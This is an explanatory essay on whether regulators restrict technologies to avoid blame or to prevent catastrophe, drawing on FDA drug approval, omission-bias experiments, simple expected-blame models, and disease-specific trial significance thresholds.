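# Why regulators and companies restrict technologies: avoiding blame or preventing catastrophe

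## The two motives and why they are hard to tell apart

Governments and companies sometimes restrict a technology by banning it, delaying it, or attaching conditions to its use. They may do so for at least two reasons. The people in charge may fear being blamed if the technology hurts someone, or they may want to lower the chance of a rare, very large disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. These motives can lead to restrictions on different technologies. An official can be far more frightened of a product that injures a handful of people on live television than of one with a tiny chance of killing millions.

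The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and it can make two kinds of mistake, either of which can kill patients. It can allow a drug that turns out to do more harm than good (a wrongful approval), or block or delay one that would have done more good than harm (a wrongful refusal). Much of the literature calls these type 1 and type 2 errors.

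People who die from a drug the FDA wrongly approved are easier to identify than people who die because it delayed a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, describes a hypothetical boy who falls gravely ill from a new drug. His parents and doctors know what he took, reporters can film him in his hospital bed, and everyone can find out who approved the drug. If the boy instead dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured, his parents may never hear of that drug. A statistician might estimate years later how many people died because of the delay, but not which people. According to the essay, wrongful approvals also tend to get corrected because injuries bring complaints and lawsuits, while a wrongful refusal can stand for years with nobody pressing to reverse it. *Visible harm* is harm with identifiable victims that people can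 trace to a decision, and in this setting nearly all of it comes from approvals.

Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, reportedly complained that he could find no congressional committee that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while the hearings attacking approvals were too many to count. Townhall's *What Do the Dems Do After They've Done Their Worst* (2014) dates the remark to 1974. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* words it slightly differently but with the same gist. Both sources are hostile to the agency, so the exact wording is uncertain.

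Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed human insulin made by gene splicing, the first drug of its kind, in the early 1980s. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he recalls that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence for the drug was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look". Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday and persuaded the supervisor's boss to approve it. This is one man's recollection, in an essay that argues for moving much of the FDA's work to outside bodies. If he reports it correctly, the refusal was a *defensive decision*, because the supervisor knowingly chose a worse option for the organisation to protect himself.

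AIDS is the exception that everyone in this literature mentions. Patients' groups followed particular drugs through review and complained publicly about delays, and by Miller's account they forced the agency to move faster. They could do so because they knew which drugs were awaiting approval, whereas most victims of a wrongful refusal know only what disease they have.

### Blame avoidance

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians who understand this will keep awkward matters off the agenda, hand decisions to others, find a scapegoat or join the winning side. They will even give up powers that could have earned them credit. For instance, a legislature that ties pensions to inflation by formula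 gives up credit for each rise to avoid blame for each cut.

Such lopsided blame can lead to caution even when an official means well and judges every probability correctly. Suppose that a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal would cause the same number of deaths. Someone who cares only about lives should approve any drug that is more likely to help than harm. But an official who expects nine times as much blame for a wrongful approval as for a wrongful refusal will approve a drug only if its chance of harm is below 10%. Every drug whose chance of harm is between 10% and 50% stays off the market, although approving it would save lives on average.

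Weaver wrote about politicians, and the British political scientist Christopher Hood extended the idea to officials and their organisations. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, gives an example from food safety. During the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, some Conservative ministers in Britain had rashly said that beef was safe, and had suffered for it. The Labour government that followed was anxious to avoid the same fate and banned the sale of beef on the bone. Public opinion promptly turned against the ban, and people who defied it became martyrs of a sort. Ministers who restrict something to avoid blame can therefore be blamed for the restriction itself.

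In his later book, *The Blame Game*, Hood finds blame avoidance at every level of government. It takes the form of spin, organisational charts that leave responsibility with somebody else, and operating routines that protect the staff who follow them. Restrictions on technology mostly fall into the last category. Boerbaitz, in *Book Review — The Blame Game*, takes Hood's central claim to be that blame is a lasting presence in public institutions. Hood does not think blame is all bad, since it can help establish who was responsible for what.

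*Blame avoidance* means choosing what protects the decision-maker from criticism, lawsuits or dismissal, whether or not it is also best for the public. *Blame-driven caution* means restricting a technology because people would hold someone responsible for any harm it caused.

*Catastrophe-driven caution* is restriction meant to lower the chance of a rare disaster on a very large scale. A *catastrophic risk* is a small chance of very many deaths or comparable damage, and laws that use the idea set their own thresholds. An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but about 99% of humanity would survive it. Unlike extinction, it would leave people alive to hold inquiries.

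### Omission bias

Regulators hear more about approvals than about refusals partly because the victims of mistaken approvals are easier to find. Another reason may be *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more severely than equal harm done by not acting. It could lead people to blame regulators more for mistaken approvals even if the victims of mistaken refusals were just as easy to find.

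In a classic study, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students to judge John, a club tennis player who is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John keeps quiet. John's intention and Lendl's stomach ache are the same in both endings. Across this and similar scenarios, participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful act, and those who did tended to say that omissions do not really cause outcomes.

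Spranca and colleagues point out that the distinction between harmful acts and harmful omissions is often sensible, because people who fail to act may not have known better, while people who go out of their way to cause harm usually mean it. The bias is treating acts and omissions differently even when knowledge and intention are the same.

The finding has held up reasonably well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 participants and found the effect again. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* tested twelve kinds of wrongdoing, from cheating in an exam to euthanasia. Participants judged the omission less wrong in eleven of them, and the result for the twelfth was borderline. A meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard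 deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that journals have favoured positive results. The effect is stronger when people assign blame than when they make decisions themselves.

It does appear in decisions, however. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes a scenario, devised by the psychologists Ritov and Baron, in which a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine prevents the disease but can have fatal side effects. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept the vaccine as long as it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many people refuse it even when its death rate is lower than that.

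People may choose that way because they expect others to judge them. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, tested this with a game for money. One player, the owner, had a dollar. Another, the taker, had fifteen seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the clock run out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so doing nothing left both worse off than taking 90 cents. With nobody watching, 28% of takers let the clock run out. When a third player could fine the taker up to 30 cents, 51% did. A second experiment added the option of an even split, and the threat of a fine still raised the figure from 21% to 49%.

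The takers were right to expect lighter punishment for inaction. In the first experiment, the third players fined them about 14 cents on average for letting the clock run out and 21 cents for taking the 90 cents. DeScioli and colleagues also ran a version in which the taker had to actively select the 85-cent outcome. In that version, the threat of a fine made no significant difference to how many takers chose it, and the fines for it were heavier than those for taking the 90 cents. The option had therefore attracted takers in the first experiment because it required no action.

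The players were strangers online, playing for cents, and a taker seeks personal gain in a way that a drug reviewer does not. Still, the game isolates the mechanism that the FDA's critics describe, in which the prospect of punishment pushes people towards inaction that leaves everybody worse off.

The analogy is limited because omission bias favours inaction, which does not always mean restriction. An official who delays a decision on a drug application resembles the taker who lets the clock run out. But a minister who bans a food already on sale is acting, and the public can resent it, as the British government found when it banned beef on the bone. The bias should therefore protect the makers of established products about as much as it obstructs the makers of new ones.

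### The question as LessWrong put it

A short 2023 exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members often write about dangers from artificial intelligence, usefully framed the question of how far this applies to the largest risks. The exchange was in the comments on qbolec's post *What does it take to ban a thing?* (2023), which looked at how societies came to ban child labour, chemical weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. qbolec claimed no expertise and relied on about one article per case, but concluded that moral conviction had rarely been enough and that producers tended to oppose a ban until it stopped hurting their profits.

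One commenter suggested medical technology as a further case, since safety rules slow so much of it down. The commenter thought the motive was mostly to avoid blame and had little to do with large-scale risk, but added that this might be enough to guard against some kinds of existential risk. The discussion included no evidence for the claim about motive or the conjecture about its effect. The conjecture is still attractive, because far more officials worry about their careers than about human extinction. If fear of blame leads them to restrict technologies that could cause a catastrophe, the world is somewhat safer than it looks.

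The reply accepted the point about medicine but questioned how widely it applies. Governments, it argued, are least likely to ban a technology that is already established, highly profitable and of irreplaceable military value. They give great weight to national defence and to the thought that competitors will go ahead regardless. In terms of blame, a government is more likely to be blamed for refusing a military technology than for refusing a drug. Patients who miss out on an unapproved drug do not know it, but generals and manufacturers know exactly what they have been denied. Voters can also punish a government for falling behind a rival, so fear of blame may push it towards building the technology.

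Elsewhere in the discussion, one participant could not think of anything that humanity had banned purely because of existential risk. Others suggested ozone-damaging chemicals as the nearest precedent, though one of them conceded that manufacturers had reasonably profitable substitutes to sell.

### Three questions about any restriction

The LessWrong comment moves quickly from why medical rules exist to what they might prevent. Much writing about regulation does something similar, and it helps to separate three questions: why someone adopted a rule, whether it is too strict, and what it prevents.

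Knowing the motive for a rule does not settle whether it is too strict or what it prevents. The FDA's critics tend to argue that because officials fear blame, they must be refusing too much. That fear is some reason to suspect as much, but establishing it requires counting both the lives that refusals save and the lives they lose, which is a separate and much harder task. Likewise, a rule intended to prevent extinction may do nothing to prevent it, and better air filters hold back the same viruses whether a laboratory director installs them for fear of a lawsuit or a pandemic.

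Motives are also hard to establish because the same rule can help avoid blame and prevent catastrophe. A minister who tightens the rules on dangerous pathogens may fear both a pandemic and the inquiry that would follow, and may not know which fear influenced the decision more.

The two motives are even harder to tell apart when officials sincerely believe in caution. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, the blogger Scott Alexander harshly criticizes the agency's decisions but does not think its staff are fools. He argues that they are doing the best they can under a mandate in which people call for them to be punished for a bad approval but ignore any number of delays. Officials who work for years under such a mandate may well come to believe that the cautious choice is the right one. They would then truthfully deny that they were thinking about blame, even though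 blame had shaped the agency where they learned how cautious to be.

Miller's essay describes a case that either motive could explain. In 1999 a patient died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA stopped that trial, the university's other gene-therapy studies, similar studies at other universities, and two cancer experiments at the drug company Schering-Plough. Miller calls this a gross overreaction by an agency protecting itself, and notes that nobody had yet identified the cause of the death. But an unexplained death is also a fair reason to stop giving people similar treatments until someone explains it. A regulator afraid of bad publicity could have given the same order as one who thought only of the patients. With the insulin application, Miller heard his supervisor state the reason, but outsiders almost never hear regulators do that.

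## Work out what each motive would predict

Outsiders usually have to infer officials' motives from what they restrict and when, so it helps to work out beforehand what each motive would lead officials to do. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any decision by fear of blame, since a minister might ban something to avoid blame for the harm or permit it to avoid blame for the ban. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, makes a related criticism that analysts often invoke credit and blame as motives without understanding them well.

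### A model of the decision

Imagine a regulator who must either approve or refuse a technology. Let *p* be the probability that the technology does serious harm, *H* the number of people it would kill in that case, and *B* the number of lives it would save. A regulator who cares only about public welfare refuses when

*p* × *H* > *B*

Real regulators also weigh injuries, money and much else, but counting only deaths keeps the arithmetic short.

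A regulator who cares only about blame compares the blame to expect from approving with the blame to expect from refusing. Harm leads to blame only if several things happen. Somebody has to see the harm and trace it to the decision. They have to do so while the official still has a career to lose, and enough people must remain to impose a punishment. If *s*, *t*, *c* and *a* are the chances of these four things, each assuming that the ones before it have happened, and *K* is the penalty, the expected blame for approving is

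*p* × *s* × *t* × *c* × *a* × *K*

The expected blame for refusing has the same form but different values, and the official refuses when the blame for approving is larger.

*H*, the number of deaths, does not appear in the second formula. It affects the result indirectly through *s* and *K*, because a bigger disaster is easier to see and usually brings a harsher penalty. But the penalty has a ceiling for officials, who have only one career to lose, and for companies. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company that built it and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll was one million or two million.

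The model depends on how much blame officials expect, and they may expect more than they would get. In two survey experiments reported in a preprint, *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, political elites cared how easily voters could connect a policy's effects to the politicians behind it, but prospective voters were indifferent. If that holds generally, some officials are guarding against blame that the public would not assign.

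### A drug that saves many people and might kill a few

In a hypothetical case, a new drug would save 1,000 people, but there is a 10% chance that it has a side effect that would kill 50. The expected number of deaths is 5 if the drug is approved and 1,000 if it is refused. Even if the side effect is real, the drug would save 950 more people than it kills. A regulator who cares about welfare would approve it without much hesitation.

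Now suppose an official cares only about blame, and being blamed for the 50 deaths would cost them ten years' pay. Suppose also that if the side effect is real, there is an 80% chance that people notice the deaths and trace them to the approval while the official is still in the job. The expected penalty for approving is then 10% × 80% × 10 years, or nearly ten months' pay.

If the official refuses the drug, 1,000 people die of their disease, but it is hard to identify them as victims of the refusal. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a journalist or a legislative committee works out what happened and makes the official suffer the same penalty. The expected penalty for refusing is then about five weeks' pay, so the official refuses. The refusal prevents an expected 5 deaths but results in 1,000.

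The official will keep refusing as long as the chance of blame for a refusal is below 8%, so the 1% figure need not be exact. The AIDS campaigners raised that chance by making the victims of delay visible. They may have done less to raise the penalty, since officials could always reply that delaying experimental drugs was their job, as *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out.

### An experiment that will almost certainly go well

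These figures are invented too. A laboratory wants to run an experiment on a dangerous virus. Each year it runs, the experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. The knowledge gained would save 20 lives a year. A regulator who cares about welfare refuses, because the expected deaths are five times the number of lives saved.

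For an official with a four-year term, however, the chance that the disaster happens during that term is 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Even if everybody would trace it to the laboratory and to the official who approved the work, and the official would lose forty years' pay, the expected penalty is less than half a day's pay.

Refusing also causes the official trouble immediately. The scientists know what the official has denied them, and they can complain to the minister and the newspapers. If dealing with them is as unpleasant as losing a week's pay, the official is better off approving the experiment. Refusing would be worthwhile only if the pandemic were as bad for the official as losing about 480 years' pay.

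The same fear of blame therefore makes the official far too strict about the drug and too lax about the experiment.

A common explanation for such laxity is that politicians do not stay in office long enough. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) argues that moderately priced precautions such as sirens and public education would be worth their cost against a tsunami that kills 250,000 people about once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. In *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, an article for Project Syndicate, he observes that politicians with limited terms will discount such a disaster because it will probably happen after they leave. On his figures, a politician with a four-year term has about a 96% chance of leaving office before the tsunami comes.

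Longer terms would help with tsunamis but would do little about the experiment. Even over forty years in office, an official would face only a 1 in 2,500 chance of the pandemic and an expected penalty of about four days' pay, which is still less than the week's pay that refusing would cost. When a disaster is rare enough, the maximum penalty matters more than the length of the term.

Fox and Van Weelden (2015) reach a similar result with a different model in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*. Voters in the model cannot observe a policymaker's ability or precautions, so they judge him by what happens. If a crisis is rare enough, a policymaker who wants to keep his job neglects to prevent it, even when it could be catastrophic and prevention would make voters better off. He instead puts his effort into things that benefit voters as long as no crisis occurs. Because this result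 depends on voters being unable to see the precautions, it fits laboratory inspections better than a ban that a minister announces on television.

### Extinction

The expected blame for human extinction is zero however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to punish anyone, which makes *a*, and therefore the product, zero. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6 over the coming century, an estimate that the minister Andrew Leigh cited in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026). An official who believed that estimate would still expect no blame for extinction.

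The official would still have a motive of self-preservation, since they would die too. Weil makes this point in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, but considers self-preservation a weak substitute for holding people accountable for everyone else's deaths. Suppose the experiment threatened extinction instead of a pandemic, with the same 1 in 25,000 chance over four years. The official's own risk of death would be small enough for many people to ignore, but the expected loss would be about 320,000 lives, not counting future generations.

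Blame could still do some good if people assigned it for near misses. Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should make its developer pay for the risk as well as the harm. He says this works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, such damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as anyone could insure, but with only 10, they would probably be too weak to deter the worst risks. The same probably applies to officials, whose fear of blame for small accidents will protect the public from a large one only if the two have similar causes.

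### What to look for

A regulator who cares about welfare responds to the probability and size of the harm and to the benefits of the technology. One who fears blame also responds to whether people will see the harm, whom they will blame and how severely. Researchers can tell the two motives apart by comparing cases where exposure to blame varies but the danger and benefits stay roughly the same.

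| What varies | Blame-driven caution | Catastrophe-driven caution |
|---|---|---|
| The harm becomes easier to see or trace, but no more dangerous | Rules tighten | Rules stay as they were |
| Liability for the harm rises or falls, but the danger does not | Strictness rises and falls with liability | Strictness stays the same |
| A recent accident attracts attention but reveals little about the danger | Rules tighten, then relax as attention fades | Rules change little |
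| A disaster is possible but has never happened | Few limits, unless people would punish their absence | Limits wherever the expected harm exceeds the cost of preventing it |

Most officials probably have both motives, so the results will usually be a matter of degree. If a regulator becomes somewhat stricter when liability rises, and nothing else has changed, fear of blame explains at least the added strictness. The comparison can also detect the influence of blame on officials who sincerely believe in caution, because it relies on their actions rather than their stated motives.

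**Visibility.** If regulators restrict technologies to avoid blame, rules should tighten as more people learn of a danger, even if the danger itself hasn't changed. Asbestos fibres were no more dangerous in the 1970s than in the 1930s, but far more people knew about the danger. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* examines US asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s and tries to predict when Congress will claim credit and when it will avoid blame. In its theory, politicians' positions depend partly on what the public perceives, which politicians can influence by making information harder to obtain. Long histories like this are useful because public knowledge changes while the substance does not. But experts usually learn more over the same period, and a regulator who thinks only of welfare should respond to what they learn. If people start to notice the victims of a restriction, fear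 of blame should loosen the rule instead.

The best way to see how liability affects restrictions is to compare people who decide about the same technology but face different penalties. A change in the law over time is harder to interpret, because legislators may have raised liability after learning that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought. Even if people clearly respond to liability, that doesn't show they are too cautious, because the usual argument for liability is that it makes companies take account of harm to others that they might otherwise ignore.

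**Recent events.** An accident can be evidence about risk. If engineers thought that a type of reactor would fail once in a million years and it fails in its third year, they and the regulator should raise their estimates of the risk. The test therefore works only for accidents that were frightening but uninformative, and people will disagree about which ones those were. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a related difficulty, which is that the events people cite may not have caused their opposition. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of deliberately infecting research volunteers still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, but they might have objected anyway and cited these events because they are memorable. The article leaves open how much of the opposition the events caused.

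A disaster does not always lead to stricter rules. Galanis (2026), a theoretical paper on climate policy, argues that a disaster can convince people of a danger but reduce what governments do about it, because recovery uses up the resources that new policies would need. A government that does nothing after a disaster may therefore still fear blame but lack the resources to act.

Restrictions aimed at disasters that have never happened may be the most revealing comparison, because officials gain little protection from blame by preventing something nobody expects. A regulator who limits a profitable technology to prevent such a disaster probably has another motive. The exception is when a law requires officials to guard against an unprecedented disaster, because somebody can catch them breaking the law even if the disaster never comes. Fear of blame may then explain why the officials comply,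 but it does not explain why the legislature passed the law.

A regulator who wants to prevent catastrophes should still turn down precautions that cost more than they save. Posner thinks that moving people away from the coast would protect them from tsunamis even better than sirens would, but that in most places the cost would exceed the savings. Refusing to pay for a precaution therefore doesn't prove that a regulator is indifferent to catastrophe.

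Strictness is hard to measure. Companies that expect a refusal may never apply, so an agency that refuses few applications can still be very strict. Officials can also avoid a plain yes or no by delaying a product or allowing it for only some patients, which can limit blame from both supporters and opponents of approval.

The form of a restriction may also indicate its motive. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, studied how British authorities managed six risks, three of which had brought strong demands for more openness. They compared the organisations' responses in those three cases with hypotheses ranging from compliance to changing as little as possible. The responses best fitted the hypothesis that the organisations wanted to limit blame and liability. For instance, agencies that supervised people released from prison after sexually abusing children began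 to share decisions and follow written checklists. Many of the officials interviewed acknowledged that the checklists would help defend them if someone reoffended. Police and probation officers also protected themselves by rating many people as high risk, which made those people harder to house.

Hood and Rothstein acknowledge that shared decisions and checklists can also make the public safer, so finding them does not establish the motive. Their study was small, and they revised their hypothesis to fit the same three cases they had studied. It is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for proving that these practices are common.

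### Other explanations

Even if a restriction does little to prevent catastrophe, avoiding blame may not be the reason for it. There are at least four other explanations, and some of them predict the same results as blame avoidance in some of the comparisons above.

#### Industry capture

A captured regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. It would probably be lenient about their products and strict about those of their competitors, whether or not anyone would notice the harm. If a rule keeps a new product off the market but allows an established one that is more dangerous, and the dangers of both are equally visible, capture is a serious possibility. But omission bias could have the same effect, since it also favours what people already use.

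A regulator that fears blame can look captured when the company it regulates is best able to expose its mistakes, because it may go easy on that company even without a bribe. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, uses the length of regulators' terms to tell the two explanations apart, and finds that American utility regulators behave more as if they feared criticism than as if companies had captured them.

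#### Public demand

Officials may restrict a technology because voters want them to, which is a respectable reason in a democracy even when the voters are wrong about the danger. If this is the motive, strictness should follow public opinion, even where officials have secure jobs and nobody could trace the harm to them. If only officials with something to lose become stricter, avoiding blame is the better explanation. Public demand is a poor explanation for the British ban on beef on the bone, because the public immediately opposed it.

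Public demand and blame are hard to separate when a disaster has never happened, because both predict neglect. Wiener (2016) attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes partly to psychology. People find it hard to imagine what they have never experienced, and their concern does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. He adds that the threat of punishment is too weak to deter those who create such risks, which is the problem with *a* and *K* in the model. If he is right, strict limits meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened probably did not begin with public demand.

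#### Moral objection

Some people oppose a practice because they think it is wrong in itself. We would expect them to keep opposing it even if the danger became very small, or if nobody could blame them for allowing it. We would also expect them to prefer a ban to safety conditions, since making the practice safer wouldn't remove their objection.

Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, are a difficult case. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first one for a Covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. The article attributes the historical rarity of challenge trials to ethical concerns, which the boards that review medical research enforce. Fear of blame would explain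 it too, because if a deliberately infected volunteer died, everyone would know whom to hold responsible. One way to separate the explanations would be to find out whether a board with complete legal protection and anonymity would still refuse, as a board with a moral objection would.

#### Honest uncertainty

A regulator may be strict because nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none of them suffers a particular side effect. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people took the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer the side effect. Asking for a larger trial might therefore be reasonable.

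A regulator who wants to prevent catastrophe should try to reduce uncertainty about the risk, and should relax the rule if the evidence is reassuring. One who fears blame has less reason to do either. Asking for another study lets that regulator delay the decision and present the delay as diligence. One useful way to distinguish the two motives is to check whether the regulator says in advance what result would be enough for approval, and accepts that result when it comes.

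People can also handle uncertainty badly without thinking about blame. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA gives far too much weight to wrongful approvals compared with wrongful refusals. In their account, the desire to avoid blame makes this bias worse, so some of the excess caution would remain if the blame disappeared. They also note that many risks come to light only after a drug is on the market. Refusing a drug until its risks are known can therefore mean never learning them, and a regulator who mainly wanted to learn would sometimes approve the drug for a limited group of patients and monitor them.

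## Compare how strict a rule is with the harm it prevents

Officials who restrict technologies to prevent harm should be strictest where the expected harm is greatest and where people lose least from the restriction. Researchers can test for this pattern without knowing whom the public would blame, by estimating how much harm each of several rules prevents and checking whether the strictest rules prevent the most. Strictness is usually hard to measure, but in drug approval a single number measures much of it.

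In a typical late-stage trial, half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. Patients who take a useless drug may still do better by luck, so the company and the FDA agree beforehand how large the difference must be to count as a success. By convention, they set it so that a useless drug would succeed 2.5% of the time. This percentage is the *false-positive threshold*, and it is normally the same for a mild illness as for a fatal one. A lower, stricter threshold lets fewer useless drugs through, but it also makes more working drugs fail unless the trial is larger.

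### The best threshold for each disease

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that a threshold of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer would minimise harm to patients. An earlier working paper with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives single figures of 27.9% and 1.2% and shows how to derive them.

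The calculation starts by putting a price on each error, measured in lost health. Refusing a working drug leaves patients with their disease, so its cost per patient depends on how bad the disease is:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The data come from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States. "Years lived with disability" weights each year of illness by its severity, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Mild anaemia counts as 0.005 and the terminal phase of cancer without medication as 0.519. On this measure pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

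Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without any benefit. Montazerhodjat and Lo applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general and got a harm of 0.07 per patient. Refusing a working drug is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but for prostate cancer, approving a useless drug is 1.4 times as bad as refusing a working one.

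The trial itself also harms people's health. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it in the trial suffer its side effects. If it works, everyone with the disease has to wait for the result, and a larger trial means a longer wait. The model assumes that adding one patient to each half of the trial does 0.004% as much harm as never approving the drug, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each half does 4% as much.

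Finally, the model assumes a 50% chance that the drug works, and looks for the trial size and the bar that together minimise the expected cost. For a trial of a given size, the best bar is

*d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*

where *d* is the average result that a working drug would produce, measured in standard errors, *R* is the cost of refusing a working drug divided by the cost of approving a useless one, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the two errors are equally bad, ln(*R*) is zero and the bar is halfway between the average results of a useless drug and a working one. The bar goes down if refusing a working drug is worse, and up if approving a useless one is worse.

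The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each half, which makes *d* about 2.8. The halfway point is 1.4, but the severity of the disease lowers the threshold to about 0.6, which a useless drug would pass 27.9% of the time. The best trial for prostate cancer has 2,414 patients in each half, which makes *d* about 4.3. The halfway point is 2.2, and the low severity of the disease raises the threshold slightly, to 2.25, which a useless drug would pass only 1.2% of the time. The prostate cancer test is stricter mostly because its trial is larger and so distinguishes working drugs from useless ones more reliably.

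Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for 25 leading causes of premature death, of which these are seven:

| Disease | Americans with the disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
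| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The standard 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which are diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The list contains only major killers, and many drugs treat milder conditions, so this split doesn't show that the FDA is too strict four times out of five. Even within the list, those five diseases account for about 74 million cases, compared with 23 million for the other 20.

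The FDA's threshold is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, as we would expect when an agency applies one number to very different diseases. If the FDA were simply too afraid of wrongful approvals, we would expect the threshold to be too strict for nearly every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the conventional values came to clinical trials from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less damage than wrongly rejecting a cancer drug.

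There is still some sign of lopsided caution. Running the calculation backwards shows how harmful each error would have to be, relative to the other, for a conventional trial to be the best one. For a trial with a 2.5% significance threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, the formula implies that approving a useless drug is about three times as bad per patient as refusing a working one. That ratio might be right for a mild illness, but it is very wrong for cirrhosis.

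### What moves the result

The best threshold depends heavily on the drug's estimated chance of working before the trial begins. If that chance is 60% instead of 50%, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and a useless drug would pass more often than not. A drug with poor prospects would need a much stricter threshold.

Another assumption may make the FDA look stricter than it is. The model assumes that a working drug would remove the whole burden of the disease, so it counts all of that burden as the harm of refusing the drug. Few cancer drugs are that effective. If a drug for pancreatic cancer would remove only a tenth of the burden, refusing it would be about as bad as approving a useless drug, and the same formulas would give a best threshold of roughly 3.5%, close to the standard. For prostate cancer, the same change lowers the best threshold to about 0.1%.

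The model is also biased in the other direction. Its severity figure for prostate cancer is an average over 3.7 million men, most of whom are not close to death, so a drug for men whose cancer has spread would deserve a higher threshold than 1.2%. The model also uses 0.07 for the side effects of every drug, although some are far more toxic than others, and it assumes the worst case, in which every useless drug has side effects.

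There is therefore little reason to trust the exact percentages. Their order is more reliable, because it is hard to think of reasonable assumptions that would make the same threshold best for both a disease that kills most patients within a year or two and one that most patients live with for decades.

### Where the FDA stands in 2026

The FDA has begun to move away from a uniform standard, though mostly in drafts. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. According to the guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), conventional trials almost always use the 2.5% threshold, but companies may propose other criteria for success, including ones that minimise the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug and from not approving an effective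 one. Such criteria can take account of how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Isakov and colleagues take essentially the same approach.

The answer depends heavily on a drug's prospects before the trial, so it matters who estimates them. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, welcomes the draft and discusses a more sceptical commentary by Evans and colleagues, who worry that companies will supply their own favourable assumptions. Gelman agrees that a bad assumption can produce a bad result, so he wants companies to state their assumptions openly. One of his readers thought the regulator should set the assumptions. Gelman answered that companies already choose much else in a trial's design and may choose this too if they can justify it.

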